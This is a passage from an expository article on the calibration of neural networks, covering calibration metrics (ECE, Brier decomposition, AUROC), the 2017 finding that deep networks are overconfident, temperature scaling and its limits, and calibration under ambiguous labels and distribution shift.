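# Calibration of neural networks across architecture, scale and preference fine-tuning

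## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks that classify images and language models that answer questions also produce probabilities, which can be checked the same way. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be right.

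People rely on these probabilities when they decide which outputs to check. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give the example of a medical system that passes an image to a physician only when the classifier has low confidence in its reading, so the physician never sees the images it misreads with high confidence.

The small neural networks of the early 2000s were mostly well calibrated. The deeper, more accurate networks that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) were overconfident, meaning their average confidence was higher than their accuracy. Many later image models and large language models were well calibrated again, but language models tend to become less calibrated when developers train them on human preferences. Understanding these changes requires some definitions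 and a sense of how reliable the measurements are.

### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of $K$ options. For each input it computes one raw score per option, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. Doubling every logit keeps the answer the same but raises the confidence to 0.87. Two networks can therefore give identical answers but assign them quite different probabilities. This is why temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number) can correct a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

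A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose options are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, with a loss that depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example responses, normally with the same loss. Unlike pretraining and SFT, which fit the model's probabilities to existing text, preference fine-tuning moves the model towards responses that people prefer or that a model of their judgements scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference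 optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. For free-text answers, they may ask the model to state a probability (verbalized confidence), or sample many responses and use the fraction that give the most common answer (semantic confidence). The measures below apply to any of these numbers.

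Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the correct answer. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single answer given with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong. It also depends on the population of inputs, so a model may be well calibrated on one kind of photograph and poorly calibrated on another. No finite test can check calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

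A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated model and below it for an overconfident one. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large dip may come from only a few cases.

### Three measures on one example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at confidence 0.6, and 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.6 at confidence 0.6, but only 0.75 at confidence 0.9. Over all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.69.

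Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here that gives $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

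$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr)^2}$$

In the example, the root-mean-square calibration error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.15^2} = \sqrt{0.0135}$, or about 0.116. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins this error is never below the ECE. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) estimates it using bins of about 100 predictions each, which vary in width because confidence values are very unevenly spread.

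The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is $45 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.81 + 24 \times 0.16 + 16 \times 0.36 = 22.2$, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222.

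Conventions for this score differ. The formula above scores only the chosen answer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) averages the squared differences over all $K$ options, while *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sums them and flips the sign, so that higher is better. With two options, averaging gives 0.222 again and summing gives 0.444 before the sign change. With more than two options, the score for the chosen answer and the score for all options are different quantities.

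The Brier score mixes two things, and it is possible to pull them apart. Take all predictions at confidence $c$, and let $a$ be their accuracy. Their average squared error is $(a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$. Averaging over all confidence levels gives the split that Ren and colleagues use:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a - c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(1 - a)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

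In the example, the calibration term is 0.0135, the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is $0.6 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.2085$, and the two add up to a Brier score of 0.222. Refinement is the Brier score that would remain if the model's calibration were completely fixed. It is small when accuracy within each confidence level is close to 0 or 1, so that the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Almost all of this model's Brier score is refinement, even though its calibration is visibly poor.

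Meteorologists worked out most of this first, and their terms are still used alongside the newer ones. They call the calibration term "reliability". *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the refinement term, whereas Gneiting and Raftery use it for the concentration of the forecasts themselves, regardless of outcomes. Murphy's 1973 decomposition expresses refinement as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate of correct answers, and here it is $0.69 \times 0.31 = 0.2139$. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, here 0.0054.

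### Calibration without skill

A second forecaster gives the same 100 answers but attaches a confidence of 0.69 to every one. Exactly 69% are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) makes the same point with a set of pictures, half dogs and half cats, where a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture is calibrated but "not very useful".

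AUROC measures the missing ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which make 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 of them and the two are tied in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58. Every pair is a tie for the constant forecaster, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The table also includes the first model after a correction that replaces confidence of 0.9 with 0.75.

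| | Original model | Always 0.69 | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.2085 |
| Calibration term | 0.0135 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.2085 | 0.214 | 0.2085 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The constant forecaster and the corrected model have the same ECE. The Brier score distinguishes them, but it also ranks the constant forecaster above the original model, even though the original model's predictions contain some information about where its mistakes are. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general condition that a forecast beats the constant base rate only if its resolution is larger than its calibration term. The original model fails this condition, with a resolution of 0.0054 and a calibration term of 0.0135. The correction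 removes the calibration term and leaves AUROC and refinement unchanged, because it changes the predicted probabilities without merging the two groups or reversing their order.

According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), the constant base rate is the only perfectly calibrated forecast with no discrimination. Any other calibrated model has some skill, though possibly very little, and its calibration error does not measure how much.

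Refinement and AUROC are closely related, but a classifier can have the best possible refinement and the worst possible AUROC. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always predicts the exact opposite of the truth. Its outputs separate the positive and negative cases perfectly, so its resolution is as high as possible and its refinement term is zero. Its AUROC is 0 because AUROC, unlike resolution, depends on whether positive cases get higher scores than negative ones. Its calibration term is 1, the worst possible.

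### Why training should produce calibration

A forecaster who wants a low ECE can state the base rate every time. The Brier score offers no such shortcut. Suppose an answer is right with true probability $q$ and the model states $p$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$ and nowhere else. A loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under mild conditions, strictly proper rules correspond one to one with strictly convex functions on the space of forecasts, so there are infinitely many of them.

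The scoring rule that matters most for neural networks is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Machine-learning researchers call its average cross-entropy or negative log likelihood, and it is the standard training loss for classifiers and next-token prediction. With $q = 0.75$, a predicted probability of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.562, and a predicted probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.655.

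Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. The linear score rewards a forecaster with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true probability of an event is 0.75, the expected reward for stating $p$ is $0.25 + 0.5p$, so the forecaster does best by stating $p = 1$. Gneiting and Raftery reject this score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which option gets the highest probability. On a two-way question, a confidence of 0.51 earns the same score as 0.99. Training on accuracy alone, if that were practical, would therefore not push the probabilities toward calibrated values.

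In expectation, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. A network will therefore be calibrated if it has unlimited data, enough flexibility to represent those probabilities and a training procedure that finds the minimum. Real training falls short of these conditions. Minderer and colleagues name two ways the guarantee fails: overfitting, where the network fits the accidents of a finite training set, and model mismatch, where no setting of its weights gives the true probabilities. How much either matters in practice is an empirical question. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) remark in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that networks trained on proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, are often miscalibrated anyway.

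### How far to trust an ECE

Most papers report ECE, usually with 15 equal-width bins, and the result depends on the choice of bins. If one count in the worked example changes, so that 30 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 are right, the model is overconfident by 15 points at 0.9 and underconfident by 15 points at 0.6, and its ECE is 0.15. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE is only 0.03 because errors of opposite sign cancel. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside any bin.

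Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, they tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after a standard correction of its confidence. With 15 bins they measured a calibration error of about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that the true error was at least twice that.

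Small samples, by contrast, tend to make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.75, the number of right answers will rarely be exactly 75, and the typical gap is about 3.5 percentage points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating models whose true calibration they knew, with confidence values distributed like those of real image classifiers. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a repair has worked. In a further simulation, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a miscalibration of 2% reliably, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%.

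The placement of the bins also matters. Networks are confident most of the time, so with equal-width bins, one or two bins near 1 hold most of the predictions and the rest are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found consistently less bias with equal-mass bins, which contain equal numbers of predictions. They also proposed adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The choice of bins affected which method of correcting confidence appeared best. In a comparison of three methods on ten image classifiers, the usual ECE gave the same best method as their most careful estimate for three classifiers, and ECE with the new rule did so for seven.

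No bin width removes the problem, because wide bins average away noise but blur the detail, while narrow bins keep the detail but leave more noise. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* therefore recommends cumulative plots instead of bins. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias and use them to find the number of bins that minimises it. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a fitted recalibration function, which predicts how often the model is right at each output. To estimate the average absolute gap, this function only has to predict correctly whether the true frequency is above or below the stated probability, which is easier than predicting the frequency itself.

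Even with better estimators, standard ECE uses only the probability of the top answer. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of a long list of other conditions. ECE would include only the 50%, although the patient most needs the 10% to be right. A stricter definition requires every probability in the output to match the frequency of its outcome. Stricter tests can give quite different results. Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data, to a network trained on ImageNet. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the average of the errors computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so a large drop in ECE is expected. Across several datasets,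 the ranking of correction methods changed with the choice of measure.

If one paper reports an ECE of 0.02 and another reports 0.03, the difference may therefore come only from different bins or test set sizes. A drop from 0.10 to 0.02 on one large test set, with the same bins, is much less likely to be an artifact of the measurement.

### The view before 2017

The main evidence before 2017 suggested that neural networks were well calibrated. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including medical records, letter recognition and particle physics. They trained each model on 4,000 cases, set aside another 1,000 to correct its probabilities, and drew reliability diagrams using large separate test sets.

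Most methods distorted their probabilities in a characteristic way. Boosted trees and support vector machines, which are trained to separate the two classes as widely as possible, bunched their predictions in the middle and rarely came near 0 or 1. Naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence, pushed its predictions to the extremes. The neural networks' points, by contrast, followed the diagonal closely. Correcting the networks' probabilities seemed to help on only one of the eight problems, and on average it made them slightly worse. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana suggested that the networks were well calibrated because a single sigmoid output (the two-class version of softmax) already applies the S-shaped adjustment that other methods need afterwards.

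The diagrams slightly overstate how well calibrated the networks were, because they show only the best-calibrated of the many variants trained for each method and problem. The other nine methods were selected in the same way, and most of them still came out distorted. A more serious limit is that the experiments covered only two-class problems with at most 4,000 training cases. Guo and colleagues used the 2005 result as their point of comparison when they tested a 110-layer network on an image problem with 100 classes.

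## The 2017 finding that accurate networks are overconfident

The image problem was CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. Guo and colleagues trained each network on 45,000 of them, held back 5,000 for later adjustments and tested on the other 10,000. They compared the 110-layer network, a ResNet, with LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998. LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test photographs and the ResNet 27.8%. But the ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. The ResNet's ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. The ResNet's reliability diagram suggests that it was overconfident at every level, in which case its average confidence was about 89%, compared with its accuracy of 72%.

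No other pair in the paper differs so much. On CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but only ten classes, the same two designs had ECEs of 3.02% and 4.6%. But miscalibration was common, with ECE typically between 4% and 10% across 19 combinations of network and dataset, including classifiers of news articles and film reviews. ECE was below 1% on only two datasets, one of house numbers and one of Reuters articles. The networks made errors on only 2% to 3% of those inputs, so their confidence could not exceed their accuracy by much. Relative to its error rate, the house-number network was about as miscalibrated as a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

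### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied four features of their networks one at a time to see what had changed since LeNet. They first made ResNets deeper while keeping 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) in each layer, then fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters. ECE grew substantially in both series, even though larger networks tended to make fewer errors. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.

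Batch normalization makes very deep networks easier to train by keeping the signals inside them in a steady range. Adding it to a 6-layer network slightly improved accuracy but made calibration worse, at both high and low learning rates. By 2017, developers were also using much less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. When Guo and colleagues increased weight decay on a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

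Guo et al. write that they "cannot claim causality", although their conclusion refers to "strong effects". The caution seems right. Changing one setting at a time shows that the setting matters for these networks on this data. But a deeper network also fits its training set more closely, reaches a lower training loss and produces different logits, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these changes on calibration.

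### How a network overfits its probabilities

Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the training loss. Cross-entropy stays above zero even when the network has the right answer, because the probability on that answer is below 1. Early in training, the network can lower the loss by getting more answers right. A large network eventually classifies nearly every training photograph correctly, and from then on it can lower the loss only by raising the probability of answers that are already right. Scaling up all the logits does this, and the loss keeps shrinking toward zero however large they get.

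The network still makes mistakes on new photographs, and larger logits raise the confidence of its wrong answers too. Suppose that in a two-class problem the network is right on every training example and on 73% of test examples and, for simplicity, that it gives every answer the same confidence.

| Confidence of every answer | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.846 |
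| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.251 |

The training loss falls by a factor of 30 while the test loss more than doubles. Accuracy is 73% in every row, so someone who watched only the error rate would not notice the rise in test loss.

Guo and colleagues observed this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test loss immediately dropped. Test loss then began to rise, but test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities while its classifications were still improving. Developers would have kept such networks because further training reduced test error, the measure most of them cared about.

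Later work filled in two parts of the explanation. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that the rise in test loss during its training run came only from misclassified examples, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports results for a convolutional network trained without any penalty on its weights. As the norm of the weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. According to the paper's theory, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps widening the margin between the classes very slowly after training error reaches zero. A wider margin can correct a few more test errors, while the growing weights make the network more confident in the errors that remain.

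The usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training when validation loss is lowest. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split that loss into calibration error and refinement error while training an 18-layer ResNet. The two errors reached their lowest values at different times, and neither was at its lowest at the usual stopping point. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards.

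Overfitting by very large networks probably doesn't fully explain overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with fewer parameters than data points are overconfident. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), the same researchers solved a simplified two-layer network exactly and found that, with well-chosen regularization, its calibration did not simply get worse as the network grew. The 2017 explanation is most convincing for the case it came from, a large network trained for hundreds of passes over a limited dataset.

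### Temperature scaling

If training has inflated all the logits by roughly the same factor, dividing them by one number should undo most of the damage. Temperature scaling finds that number in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and store the logits $\mathbf{z}_i$ and correct label $y_i$ of each.
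3. Find the temperature $T$ that minimizes the average negative log likelihood of those labels:
$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \, \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_i / T)_{y_i}$$
4. Divide the logits of every new input by $T^*$ before applying softmax.

Suppose the logits for one photograph are 4, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). Setting $T = 2$ halves the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The network still predicts the first class, but with much less confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows without limit, every class approaches the same probability.

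The held-out labels determine the temperature $T$. For example, a two-class network might have the same logit gap of 3, and so a confidence of 0.95, on each of 100 held-out examples. If it is right on 80 of them, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80. That confidence requires a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the fitted temperature is $3 / 1.39 \approx 2.16$. In real data the gaps vary between examples, and a single $T$ can only give the best compromise among them.

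Fitting $T$ is easy, and Guo and colleagues did it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum in practice, provided that the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, which is more likely with a small calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure makes an overconfident network even more confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \geq 1$ to prevent this.

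Clarté and colleagues choose $T$ without the log likelihood, setting it so that average confidence on the held-out data equals accuracy there. On eight image classifiers, this gave nearly the same temperatures as fitting by log likelihood, for example 1.79 instead of 1.73 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. In these networks, then, temperature scaling mostly brings average confidence down to accuracy, as the two-class example suggests. Every fitted temperature was above 1, so all eight networks had started out overconfident.

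Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier to two-class forecasts to test whether they were calibrated.

### One parameter against thousands

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, a 1999 method for two-class models. Platt scaling passes $az + b$ through the sigmoid function, where $z$ is the model's score and the multiplier $a$ and offset $b$ are fitted. Guo and colleagues also extended Platt scaling to many classes in two ways that are more flexible than temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, which makes 200 parameters for CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling replaces the logits with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, so each class's new score can depend on the logits of all the classes. It has 10,100 parameters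 for 100 classes.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also tested histogram binning and isotonic regression, which do not assume a formula for the correction. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It chooses both the edges and the heights of the steps from the data, whereas histogram binning fixes the edges in advance. With more than two classes, these methods correct each class's probability separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

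The table gives ECE in percent for some of their networks, measured with 15 bins.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
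| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| News articles (20 topics), 3-layer network | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |

Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images, which slightly overstates their results. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of 15 image comparisons and in none of the four text comparisons. But its ECE was never more than one percentage point above the best method's, and differences of that size may come from how the predictions were binned.

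ECE also doesn't measure whether recalibration makes a network less accurate. Unlike temperature scaling, the alternatives can change the network's answers. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised the ResNet's error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%, and histogram binning raised it to 34.8%. Histogram binning also raised the ImageNet network's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%, even though it improved the network's ECE.

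Matrix scaling failed because it had to fit more than 10,000 parameters with only 5,000 held-out photographs. It overfitted them, much as the original network had overfitted its training set. On ImageNet it would have needed about a million parameters. A richer correction might have helped if there had been enough data to fit it, so this failure is weak evidence about the shape of the miscalibration.

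Vector scaling gives better evidence. It can fit a different multiplier for each class, but the multipliers it learned were nearly the same. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that almost all of it lies along one direction, the overall size of the logits. This fits their account of training, in which the network lowers its loss by enlarging all the logits together.

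Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) test that conclusion more fairly in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. They apply temperature scaling, then fit a matrix with penalties on every departure from the temperature-scaled result. The penalties are stronger with many classes and weaker with more data. On a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the log loss by 0.602 and the penalized matrix reduced it by 0.608, while a matrix without penalties increased it by more than 35. One parameter therefore captured almost everything that a linear correction could fix in the deep network. On LeNet, temperature scaling reduced the loss by 0.134, about half the penalized matrix's reduction of 0.273. The "low dimensional" finding seems to apply to deep, overconfident networks and not to neural networks in general.

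Temperature scaling does not always improve a deep network's calibration much. One of the eight image classifiers that Clarté and colleagues tested, a RepVGG network on CIFAR-100, had an ECE of 5.3% before temperature scaling and 4.6% after it. The fitted temperature was only 1.07, so most of the network's calibration error did not come from logits that were too large overall.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score, which also reflects any loss of discrimination. On image problems with several classes, the penalized matrix method came first, and almost every method improved on the uncorrected network. Ordinary matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling. On tabular data, binning methods often did worse than no correction,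 even though they looked good on ECE. These results qualify the 2017 advice to prefer simple corrections, since thousands of parameters can help if the penalties suit the problem. But temperature scaling remains hard to beat for a developer who wants to leave the network's answers unchanged, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear correction guaranteed to do so. They also say that nobody has fully explained why it works so well, since the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in simple cases.

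### Calibration data and the data in use

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test examples all come from the same distribution. The only justification for the fitted temperature is that it worked on the held-out examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises refitting it whenever the data change. The next section covers the evidence on how badly such a change harms calibration in these and newer architectures.

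A single temperature can also fail when the data have not changed. Suppose a network produces the same logits, and so the same confidence of 0.9, for many daytime and night-time photographs, but is right on 95% of the daytime ones and 65% of the night-time ones. No temperature can correct both groups, because equal logits stay equal when divided by the same number. Overall ECE may even be close to zero if the two groups are mixed in the right proportion. Correcting the groups separately requires information that the logits do not contain.

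Fixing some calibration failures may require changing how the network is trained. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) cites several experiments in which data augmentation or a modified loss gave better calibration than temperature scaling alone. It examines a possible explanation, which is that classes overlap, so similar inputs can have different labels.

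### Labels on which people disagree

Temperature scaling also has trouble when classes overlap, because it uses one correct label per input, often chosen by majority vote. If 70% of annotators read a sentence one way and 30% another, the dataset records only the first reading. Two papers from 2026 argue that fitting to such labels makes the temperature too low.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on a group of inputs, and the model gives the majority answer with a confidence of 0.9. If the labels record only the majority answer, they all agree with the model, so a lower temperature reduces the loss by moving the model's confidence toward 1. If the labels came from individual annotators, 30% of them would disagree with the model, and the loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.7, which requires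 a higher temperature.

They first showed the effect in an artificial problem with three clusters of points, one of them ambiguous in this way. Fitting the temperature to majority labels gave $T = 0.62$. This lowered ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full range of opinion. The model therefore scored better on the standard test even though it had become worse at predicting what a randomly chosen annotator would say.

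On real data, temperature scaling still improved calibration, but not enough. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, and ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second. The table gives ECE in percent, measured against individual human labels, for two of the models Tao and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and model | Uncorrected | $T$ fitted on majority labels | $T$ fitted on all labels |
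|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 |

For the ResNet, the temperature rose from 2.03 with majority labels to 3.18 with all 51 human labels per example. With majority labels, more flexible corrections did not help. A method that chose a separate temperature for each input had an ECE of 4.40% on the ResNet, slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling. But replacing the majority label with one randomly chosen human label per example gave almost the same temperature and calibration as using all 51. Collecting several opinions is the expensive part of most labelling projects, and a developer who already has them loses information by taking a vote before calibrating.

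*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with smaller models. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted on single labels gave a worse Brier score against human opinion than one fitted on the opinions themselves. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. But Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples, so part of the difference for sentence pairs may come from ChaosNLI's unusually ambiguous sentences rather than from the labels. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting both temperatures on the same examples. Dogah also reports that the difference grows with model size, but the evidence is weak because the increase for photographs is only about 0.001 and the order is reversed on one of the two language datasets.

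How serious the criticism is depends on what the probability should describe. For sentence pairs, there may be no right answer beyond what competent readers think. If so, a model that gives 95% to a reading that only 60% of them share is overconfident. A blurred photograph, by contrast, shows either a cat or a dog, and an annotator who says "dog" may be wrong. A model that identifies the animal correctly 97% of the time, with 97% confidence, is calibrated about the animal even if people who look at the same picture disagree more often. Medical images can be like either case, depending on whether a later test settles the diagnosis. The skin-lesion results in Tao and colleagues' paper do not resolve this, because they use simulated disagreements between dermatologists.

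## Architecture, size and distribution shift in image models

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019) tested how much calibration worsens when the test data differ from the training data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They compared uncorrected networks, temperature scaling and several methods that average many predictions, including ensembles of ten separately trained networks.

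Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted photographs, but ECE rose steeply under stronger distortion. For example, a network might have 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence on clean photographs, while heavy blur lowers its accuracy to 50% but its confidence only to 65%. The network would then be overconfident by 15 points, and refitting the temperature would require labelled blurred photographs.

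Gains on familiar data often failed to carry over to shifted data. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved handwritten digits far enough, the method with the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set had the best Brier score. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. It still helped on distorted photographs, but ensembles helped more, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage probably didn't come from their larger total size.

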